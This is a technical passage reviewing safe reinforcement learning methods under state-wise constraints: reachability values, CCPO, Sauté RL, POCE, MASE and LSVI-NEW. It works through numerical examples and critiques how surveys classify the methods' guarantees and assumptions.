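Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, asks for the largest cost that lies ahead of each state. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial, describes it as aggregating infinitely many constraints into one by taking their maximum. If nothing is random, the value under policy $\pi$ is

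$$F^\pi(s) = \max_{t\ge0} C_t = \max\big(C(s,a,s'),\, F^\pi(s')\big),$$

where the maximum runs over the trajectory from $s$. A state is feasible under $\pi$ exactly when $F^\pi(s) \le w$. (The literature usually subtracts $w$ from the cost so that the limit is zero.)

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) maximizes reward with this value as a constraint, whereas earlier reachability methods addressed only safety. It requires $F^\pi(s) \le w$ at every state in the largest feasible set. This is again one constraint per state, so a multiplier network can enforce it with $F^\pi(s) - w$ in place of $V_C^\pi(s) - d$. The convergence proof uses different learning speeds for different parts of the algorithm, so that each part can be analyzed as if the faster ones had already converged. It shows that the algorithm reaches a locally optimal policy that satisfies the constraints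 throughout the largest feasible set, provided that the starting states are varied enough.

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies finding that set as the main difficulty. If the algorithm wrongly includes the car at 30 metres, it enforces a constraint that no policy can satisfy. Wrongly excluding the car at 50 metres drops the constraint even though the car could still stop.

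Learning methods often add a discount to the recursion so that repeated updates converge, but the discount can cause the first error. A common version is $F(s) = (1-\gamma)C + \gamma\max(C, F(s'))$. Suppose the limit is zero and the cost is −1 at every step until a collision with cost 1 at step $t$. The discounted value at the start is $2\gamma^t - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative if the collision is at least 69 steps away, so the state looks feasible even when the collision is unavoidable.

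Without randomness or discounting, the MMDP's value function can be computed from the reachability value. The future increase in the running maximum $M$ is $\max(F^\pi(s) - M, 0)$, so a network for $F$ doesn't need $M$ as an input. This no longer holds with randomness. Putting an average inside the maximum gives $\max(C, \mathbb{E}[F(s')])$, which can be lower than the expected maximum. The maximum-reward rule from 2020 has the same problem. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the same reachability formulation and assumes deterministic dynamics. The MMDP handles randomness correctly because it keeps $M$ in the state.

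Reachability handles repeat violations better. If a robot has already intruded by 1 cm and is heading for an intrusion of 0.5 cm, the future increments are zero but $F$ is 0.5, so the reachability constraint still pushes the policy to turn the robot away.

### Are bounds harder for a maximum?

Zhao and colleagues chose a sum of increments partly because they knew of no comparable bound for a reachability value. In the ASCPO paper, they add that no learned reachability method can evaluate the maximum together with a bound on its error. These two claims concern different errors.

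The reachability value equals the sum of increments at the start of an episode, so SCPO's bound on the expected sum also bounds the average reachability value of the starting states.

A cruder bound on the change in the expected maximum cost doesn't need increments. Suppose costs lie between 0 and $B$, and let $K$ again be the KL divergence between whole episodes under the old and the new policy. The total variation distance between the two distributions over episodes is then at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. Since the largest cost in an episode also lies between 0 and $B$, its expectation changes by at most $B\sqrt{K/2}$, which is $0.1B$ for $K = 0.02$. SCPO's allowance for prediction error in a 1,000-step episode is $200\,\epsilon_D$, which is smaller only if $\epsilon_D$ is below $0.0005B$. SCPO's bound is still more useful for training, because it also predicts which updates will lower the cost.

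The other error is in the learned value function. The theorems for SCPO and ASCPO assume exact values, so they don't bound this error either. For the discounted reachability value, a standard argument shows that if the two sides of the recursion differ by at most $e$ in every state, the learned value is off by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, or $100e$ with $\gamma = 0.99$. This bound is of limited practical use because nobody can check every state of a continuous task.

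The claim may well be right about work published by 2024. For instance, the 2022 theorem on reachability constraints describes the policy that training converges to, but doesn't bound how far a policy can exceed the limit after a single update.

### Updates that improve reward and safety together

Hao and colleagues do give a guarantee for single updates, using a different measure of future risk. Let $u(s)$ be 0 in a safe state and closer to 1 the worse the violation. The risk of a state is then

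$$U^\pi(s) = u(s) + \gamma\,\big(1-u(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^\pi(s')\big].$$

One can think of $u(s)$ as the probability that the run fails in state $s$, and of $U^\pi(s)$ as the discounted probability that it ever fails. If the first violation comes after $n$ steps and counts fully, the risk is $\gamma^n$, or about 0.37 for a violation 100 steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.99$. The risk is exactly zero only if the state is feasible under the policy, so discounting never reduces the risk of a distant collision to zero. However, the implementation uses a smooth approximation that makes the risk slightly positive in feasible states too. Judging feasibility from the learned values therefore requires a small positive threshold, and the risk of a distant collision may fall below it.

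The factor $1 - u(s)$ gives little weight to whatever follows a severe violation. Hao and colleagues say the signal is better for avoiding violations than for recovering from them, a limitation it shares with the running maximum.

Cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO) computes one direction that raises reward and another that lowers the average risk of the starting states. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and takes a weighted sum of the results. In the earlier example with speed and clearance, the reward direction is $(1, 0)$ and the direction that lowers cost is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the opposing parts gives $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. The original directions have the same length, so each result gets a weight of $1/2$, and the update direction is $(0.32, 0.64)$, which raises reward and lowers cost at the same rate.

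When the policy is exactly at the limit, SCPO's step points along $(0.64, 0.48)$, which increases reward without changing the predicted cost. CCPO has no limit, so a designer can't specify how much risk is acceptable.

If the gradients are exact and do not change too abruptly, a small enough step raises the reward and lowers the risk in every update where the two directions conflict but are not exactly opposed. The permitted step size does not depend on the angle between the directions or their relative lengths. Another theorem shows that, if the risk gradient is large wherever the risk is well above its minimum, CCPO comes within a chosen tolerance of that minimum after a bounded number of updates and stays there. After another bounded number of updates, it reaches a policy where no small change raises the reward much without also raising the risk.

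The finite number of updates can still be very large. When the tolerance for risk is small, halving it multiplies the bound on the number of updates needed to reach it by about 16. The minimum is also taken only over the policies under consideration and may be well above zero. The practical algorithm departs from the theory because it estimates the gradients from samples and omits a weighting factor from the exact risk gradient.

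Hao and colleagues tested CCPO on a braking task small enough that the best possible policy could be computed. CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting states, with an average task cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its average cost was 39.44% above the optimum. Three other methods failed from at least one starting state. This test is more informative than most because it shows how much caution worsens performance.

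The experiments also included four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The table gives the episode violation rate, followed by the reward. PCRPO also projects conflicting gradients but always weights them equally. Feasible region iteration (FRI) learns a feasible region and gradually expands it.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
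| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| PCRPO | 42.8%, 22.0 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 16.8%, 8.8 | 6.6%, 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.8%, 18.1 | 6.6%, 30.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

CCPO does well, but CPO's violation rate depends on its cost budget as well as the algorithm, because CPO can stop reducing cost once it is within budget. In the racing-car task, CCPO had a low violation rate but earned less reward than each of the other three methods in the table.

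### A remaining budget in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, eliminate the constraint by moving it into the state and the reward. The state gains the remaining budget $\eta_t$ that Wachi and colleagues use in their reductions. In its simplest form, the new reward is

$$\tilde{R}_t = \begin{cases} R_t & \text{if } \eta_t \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

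where $n$ is a large number. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the new problem without a multiplier or a trust region. Because the policy sees the remaining budget, it can become more careful as the budget runs low, and the same policy can serve several budgets.

The aim is to keep every episode within the budget with probability 1. But with a finite $n$ this is a penalty method, and the best policy may still risk a rare violation. Suppose a shortcut brings 2 extra units of reward and has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget. If the total penalty for exceeding it is 100, the expected penalty is 1, so the best policy takes the shortcut. The penalty would have to be more than 200 to prevent this. An infinite penalty would rule out every violation, but if each available policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, they would all have an expected return of negative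 infinity. Sootla and colleagues claim only that their approach comes closer to almost-sure safety, and they report that it outperforms competing methods when satisfying the constraint matters most.

The budget still limits the total cost. To limit the cost of each step, a designer could use the excess over $w$ as the cost and set the budget to zero. The first violation would make the remaining budget negative for the rest of the episode. Every later step would receive the same penalty whether or not the robot was still in the hazard zone, so the robot would again have no reason to leave it.

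### Learning from a fixed dataset

All these methods can exceed the limit while they learn. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that CPO and similar algorithms ensure safety only once training has converged. Offline reinforcement learning avoids the problem by training on recorded data instead of running the robot.

In 2024, Guan, Shen and colleagues, in *POCE*, brought the MMDP to this setting. They want to limit both the total and the largest cost, since a self-driving car may exceed the speed limit briefly, but not for long, and must never collide. Their constraints are

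$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big] \le w .$$

A limit $w$ on the peak implies the limit $d$ on the total if $w \le (1-\gamma)d$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and their budget of $d = 5$, $w$ would have to be at most 0.05. Their experiments use values of $w$ from 0.2 to 0.8, so both constraints can matter.

POCE has no multipliers. Before each policy update, it checks the highest estimated total cost and the highest estimated sum of increments among the sampled states and actions. If both are within their limits, the update raises the reward. Otherwise, the update lowers a cost that is over its limit.

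The main difficulty is judging actions that don't appear in the data. POCE lowers its reward estimates for them. For costs, it assigns an unfamiliar action the highest estimate among several actions typical of the data. This makes underestimating danger less likely, but it can still happen if the recorded driver was always careful. All the typical actions then have low cost estimates, so a reckless action gets one too. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses datasets with few violations, using a reachability value in place of the increments.

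POCE's constraint correctly adds up the increments without a discount, but the recursion that estimates this sum multiplies future increments by $\gamma$. The estimates can therefore be too low when the largest cost comes late. The recursion counteracts this error by assuming the most costly next action. The check also counteracts it by using the highest estimate in the sample, which may come from a state just before the violation.

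Guan and colleagues extended three existing offline methods with multipliers to handle both constraints, then compared them with POCE. In PointGoal, with costs between 0 and 1 and $w = 0.8$, POCE earned a reward of 12.7 with a total cost of 4.4 and exceeded $w$ at 0.09% of steps. The safest of the other three methods earned 11.3 with a total cost of 6.1 and a violation rate of 0.20%. Lowering $w$ to 0.4 raised POCE's violation rate to 0.98%, so the policy did not adapt fully to the stricter limit.

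These rates are less reassuring over whole episodes, since 0.09% is about one violation in an episode of 1,000 steps. The results include only the reward, total cost and violation rate, not the expected maximum, so they don't show whether POCE met the constraint it takes from the MMDP.

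## How surveys sort the methods

The methods in the previous section build the limit into the policy's training. Many others train the policy to maximize reward and add a module that replaces dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. In their 2023 survey, Zhao and colleagues sort both kinds by whether the limit holds only after training or also during it, and by whether a separate module enforces the limit or a single policy is trained end to end.

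### Eighteen methods in four groups

Safety during training means that every policy the method produces meets the hard limit. Safety after convergence requires this only of the final policy. The survey's table shows whether each of its 18 methods has a theoretical guarantee and which assumption it makes, if any.

| Group | Method | How it works | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After convergence, with a module | CSC | redraws actions until a learned critic accepts one | no | – |
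| | USL | corrects actions by gradient descent | no | – |
| | LPG | corrects actions with a linearized critic | no | – |
| | RL-CBF | corrects actions with a barrier function | yes | known approximate dynamics, reliable error margins |
| After convergence, end to end | Lagrangian | subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward | no | – |
| | SSAC | learns a multiplier for each state | no | ready-made energy function |
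| | AutoCost | searches for a better cost function | no | – |
| During training, with a module | RTS | chooses among plans with precomputed reach | yes | known dynamics |
| | SafeLayer | corrects actions with a linear cost model | no | linear costs |
| | ShieldNN | filters steering through a neural network | yes | bicycle model of the vehicle |
| | HJB | filters actions by reachability | yes | known dynamics |
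| | ISSA | tries actions in a simulator first | yes | exact simulator |
| | Recovery RL | hands control to a cautious second policy | no | – |
| | MIND | applies a barrier function to a learned model | yes | perfect learned model |
| | UAISSA | works like ISSA, with a learned model | yes | smooth dynamics |
| During training, end to end | Stability | expands a region around a safe policy | yes | smooth dynamics, safe starting policy |
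| | SafeExpOpt-MDP | visits only states it can safely leave again | yes | black-box dynamics |
| | SNO-MDP | expands the safe region, then seeks reward | yes | black-box dynamics |

Dynamics are smooth in this sense (Lipschitz continuous) if a change in the state or action changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change.

Ten of the 18 methods have a guarantee, and all ten make an assumption about how the robot moves. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every guarantee requires such an assumption, and that methods with weaker assumptions work on more kinds of robots. They say the dynamics of snake robots and humanoids are too complicated for such theory. A method with a weak assumption can still need many samples. UAISSA only needs smooth dynamics, but it learns them from samples on a grid over the state space. With ten grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional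 state takes a million samples and a twelve-dimensional one takes a trillion.

### Correcting one action at a time

Conservative safety critics (CSC) is typical of the modules that aim for safety after convergence. It learns a critic $Q_C(s,a)$ that deliberately overestimates the risk of an action. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the module redraws from the policy until it gets an action whose estimate is within the limit. If only one draw in a hundred meets the limit, the module needs a hundred draws per step on average.

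Other modules calculate the correction. As Zhao and colleagues write it, LPG looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal $a_0$ that meets a linear approximation of the limit:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\|a-a_0\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_C(s,a_0) + \nabla_a Q_C(s,a_0)^\top (a-a_0) \le w .$$

Suppose the action is a speed $a$, the critic's cost estimate is $0.03a^2$ and the limit is 0.6. The policy proposes a speed of 5, which has an estimated cost of 0.75. The slope there is 0.3, so the module lowers the speed to 4.5. The estimate at 4.5 is 0.6075, which is still over the limit because the module's linear approximation underestimates the curve. USL instead takes gradient steps until the critic's estimate is within the limit, but neither module helps if the critic is wrong.

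RL-CBF relies on a control barrier function $h(s)$ instead of a critic. The function is at least zero in states that the robot may enter, and the module enforces

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the clearance to a hazard and $\eta = 0.2$, the robot may use up at most a fifth of its clearance in one step. When it is 10 cm away and the policy proposes to move 5 cm closer, the module cuts the move to 2 cm.

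Clearance alone is a suitable function only for a robot that can stop instantly. For the car from the previous section, which brakes at no more than 5 m/s², a suitable function is the distance $x$ minus the stopping distance, $h = x - v^2/10$. At 20 m/s, $h$ is 10 when the obstacle is 50 metres away and −10 when it is 30 metres away. Full braking shortens both distances equally, so it keeps $h$ constant, and a car with $h \ge 0$ always has an acceptable action. But a designer must know the braking power to write down this function. RL-CBF therefore starts from an approximate model of the dynamics and learns the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error margin to each prediction.

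ISSA is a good example of a module that aims for safety during training. It needs a simulator but not the equations of the system's dynamics. A policy trained with PPO proposes an action, and ISSA searches for a nearby action whose simulated outcome keeps a hand-designed safety index at or below zero.

Modules make the policy harder to train. If the policy proposes a 5 cm move and the module allows only 2 cm, the reward reflects the shorter move and gives little information about the proposed one. Zhao and colleagues list this distortion among the field's open problems.

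### Training without a module

AutoCost belongs to the end-to-end methods that aim for safety after convergence. Standard methods leave some violations even when the limit is zero, which AutoCost attributes to the cost function. It therefore uses an evolutionary search to find better cost functions, each represented by a small neural network. Agents trained on the selected functions stopped violating the constraints, but the search takes a lot of computation and offers no guarantee.

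The method listed as "Stability", published by Berkenkamp and colleagues in 2017, is typical of end-to-end training that stays safe throughout. It starts with a safe policy and a region of states that this policy never leaves. Within that region, the robot repeatedly tries the action whose outcome is most uncertain under its model. Each measurement improves the model and may enlarge the region. In a simulation, a neural-network policy learned to balance a pendulum without letting it fall. The method needs an energy function to define the region, and suitable ones are hard to find.

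### Cases that the table handles badly

RL-CBF is in the after-convergence part of the table, although its module corrects actions throughout training and it is the only method in that part with a guarantee. SafeLayer and Recovery RL are listed as safe during training, although neither has a guarantee. The grouping seems to follow each method's aim rather than what its developers proved.

The column of guarantees isn't consistent either. The survey gives SafeLayer a "no" because its assumption of linear costs fails for most real systems, but gives MIND a "yes" on the hardly more realistic assumption that a learned neural network matches the real dynamics exactly. A "yes" can also mean different things. The survey defines safety by the hard limit, but describes the guarantees of RL-CBF and UAISSA as probabilistic in its discussion.

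The definition of safety during training does not suit offline methods such as POCE. POCE fails the definition because its intermediate policies may break the limit, but its training harms no one because nobody runs those policies.

### Other ways to sort

Wachi and colleagues organize their 2024 survey by the seven constraint formulations described earlier and record whether each method guarantees safety during training, after convergence or both. Methods that limit the total cost usually guarantee safety only after convergence, if at all, while methods that impose hard limits at each step usually guarantee it during training too. The survey is useful to a designer who already knows which constraint the task requires.

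The two surveys disagree about individual methods. Wachi and colleagues credit both RL-CBF and SafeLayer with safety during and after training. They place CSC under the CMDP budget and Recovery RL under the budget on visits to unsafe states, rather than treating them as state-wise methods, and list both without a guarantee. Either classification is defensible. CSC, for example, checks every action but trains its policy with a variant of CPO, which limits a total rather than each step.

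The ASCPO paper, by Zhao and colleagues, divides state-wise methods by the strength of their guarantees. One class limits costs in expectation, and the other keeps them within the limit with high probability or with certainty. This is the right distinction for someone deciding whether to trust a policy, but the paper applies it loosely. Its high-probability class includes CSC, USL, LPG, SafeLayer and Recovery RL, which are all marked "no" in the same group's 2023 table. It also puts reachability methods in the expectation class, although a reachability value is the largest cost itself when nothing is random.

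Kushwaha and colleagues treat state-wise limits as one of several types of safety specification, alongside limits on the probability of failure, risk measures and rules in temporal logic. They call state-wise limits instantaneous constraints and give examples such as a drone's altitude corridor, the voltage in a power grid, the pressure in a chemical plant and the dose of a drug. They note that learning methods handle such constraints poorly and usually rely on an external safety filter to enforce them. They also say that a CMDP can represent these constraints if any violation sends the agent to a final failure state with a heavy penalty. With a finite penalty, however, the best policy may still carry a small risk of failure, as in Sauté RL. The rest of their survey mostly assumes a limit on expected total cost, so it offers little help in choosing between state-wise methods.

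### Where SCPO belongs

SCPO trains one policy without a module, so it is an end-to-end method. If a designer adds the safety monitor that its developers recommend for critical applications, the complete system has a module. It is harder to decide whether SCPO is safe during training or only after convergence.

The 2023 survey, published shortly before SCPO, named guarantees after convergence as an open problem for end-to-end methods and suggested extending CPO's bounds from total to state-wise costs. SCPO does that, but Proposition 1 applies to each update, not to the end of training. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe their aim as a guarantee on the expected violation during training.

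SCPO fits neither column under the survey's definitions, because both columns require the hard limit and SCPO limits only an expected value. If a designer accepts this weaker limit, SCPO belongs with the methods that are safe during training, provided the conditions of Proposition 1 hold. Those conditions didn't hold in the published experiments, so SCPO ran without a guarantee of either kind.

Even where the guarantee applies, it permits many violations over a training run. If a violation has a cost of 1 and the limit on the expected maximum cost in an episode is 0.01, each policy may violate the rule in up to 1% of its episodes. Over 10,000 training episodes, that allows about 100 with a violation.

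In a table, Wachi and colleagues mark SCPO as safe after convergence and near-optimal in reward. The near-optimality mark looks like a mistake, since SCPO's Proposition 2 only limits how much reward one update can lose and doesn't compare the policy with the best one. The same table lists no guarantee of either kind for CPO, though SCPO's two propositions are adapted from CPO's.

Where SCPO fits among Kushwaha and colleagues' types depends on the cost function. It limits the probability of failure when costs are 0 or 1, but when costs are graded it limits the average of each episode's highest cost, which isn't on their list. ASCPO comes closest to their risk measures because it constrains a variance.

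A single table could avoid most of these problems by using separate columns for how strong each guarantee is, which policies it covers and what it assumes.

### Is safe training impossible without a model?

In the introduction to the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They call this a "fundamental limitation" and use it to justify settling for safety in expectation. They don't argue for the limitation there, but a short argument exists.

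Suppose a robot has to turn left or right on its first move. In one world, the left turn leads into a hazard zone, and in another, the right turn does. The robot can't tell beforehand which world it is in. If it turns left with probability $q$, it violates the safety constraint with probability $q$ in the first world and $1-q$ in the second. One of these probabilities is at least one half. This holds for any $q$, so no learning method can guarantee safety in both worlds.

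The argument shows that the robot needs some knowledge, but not necessarily a model of its dynamics. If it knows that standing still is safe, it can meet the hard limit forever by never moving, but then it learns nothing. To make progress, it must be able to infer the cost of an untried action from the costs of actions it has tried.

A smooth cost function allows such inferences. Suppose the limit is 0.6, driving at 10 cm/s has a cost of 0.2, and each additional cm/s adds at most 0.05. Speeds up to 18 cm/s are then certainly safe. If the robot tries 18 cm/s and measures a cost of only 0.3, speeds up to 24 cm/s are safe too. This works when the cost is how far the robot has entered a hazard zone, but not when the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the zone's edge.

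So the claim is correct if "knowledge of the dynamics" includes facts such as "standing still is safe" or "costs change gradually", but too strong if the phrase means equations of motion. A black-box simulator is a borderline case because ISSA's designer doesn't need the equations, but an exact simulator that accepts any state and action contains the same information.

The ASCPO paper calls hard constraints "intractable" in a model-free setting, a term for problems that take too much computation to solve. The robot at the fork has a different problem, because it lacks information that no amount of computation can supply.

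### A known safe action

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a single safe action can achieve. Its generalized safe exploration problem, Problem 7 in the 2024 survey, sets a hard limit that may change over time. The limit $b_t$ must hold during and after training, and the agent learns its value only at step $t$.

The survey presents three of its other problems as special cases, but this is doubtful for Problem 2, the budget on visits to unsafe states. That budget allows violations in some episodes if others have few enough, and a limit that holds with certainty can't reproduce that trade-off. The 2024 survey no longer makes this claim.

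Their algorithm, MASE, assumes an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere. It also assumes an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ of the cost with an error margin $\Gamma(s,a)$ that is correct for all states and actions at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each step then works as follows:

1. The agent chooses only among actions with $\mu + \Gamma \le b_t$. With a limit of 0.6, it may take an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 ± 0.2, but not one with 0.5 ± 0.2.
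2. If the next state offers no such action, the agent uses the emergency stop and the episode ends.
3. The action that led there receives a reward of $-c/\Gamma$ instead of its usual reward, where $c$ is a constant and $\Gamma$ is the smallest margin among the actions in the new state.

With $c = 1$, the penalty is 5 if the smallest margin is 0.2 and 100 if it is 0.01. The penalties are small early in training because the margins are wide and many stops are unnecessary. As the margins shrink, the algorithm recalculates the old penalties. Any ordinary reinforcement learning method can then train the policy.

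Wachi and colleagues report that MASE outperformed existing algorithms in a grid world and in Safety Gym without a single violation, even during training. That is a much stronger safety result than SCPO's, but much of it comes from the emergency stop. MASE checks only the cost of the next action, so the car that is 30 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s passes the check until just before impact, when the stop would have to halt it instantly. Assuming such a stop is reasonable for a slow robot with a supervisor nearby. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can be expensive and leave to future work the case where the agent has to learn its own way back.

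They also assume that the best policy stays below the limit by some positive margin, which rules out a limit of zero on non-negative costs. If each cost is either 0 or 1, a designer can set the limit to 0.5 instead.

### What safe training costs in reward

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) does not require the emergency stop. Its algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards from the end of the episode. It treats an action as safe only if every state it could lead to still has a safe action, so it would start braking in time.

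In exchange, the agent needs to know more at the start. It must have a set of states and actions within which it can safely complete an episode, because otherwise it couldn't ensure that the first episode is safe. It must also know which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. If it got this wrong, it might enter a dangerous state it had overlooked, or lose reward in every episode by avoiding the best action for fear of a state that action can't lead to. The theory also assumes that costs and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features.

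Shi and colleagues measure the price of caution by the regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that LSVI-NEW's regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{d\,H^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. $\Delta_c$ is a parameter of the safety problem. Because the regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$, four times as many episodes only double the bound, and the average loss per episode tends to zero. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of $\max(dH\sqrt{K},\, H/\Delta_c^2)$, so a small $\Delta_c$ unavoidably costs reward.

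"Near-optimal" refers mainly to the dependence on $K$. For large $K$, the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{d}\,H^2/\Delta_c$, which is at least a million when episodes have a thousand steps and $\Delta_c$ is at most 1. The upper bound is also uninformative until $K$ exceeds $d^3H^4/\Delta_c^2$, because before then it is larger than the most an agent can lose, which is $H$ per episode. With ten features and $\Delta_c = 1$, that threshold is ten million episodes if each has ten steps, and $10^{15}$ if each has a thousand.
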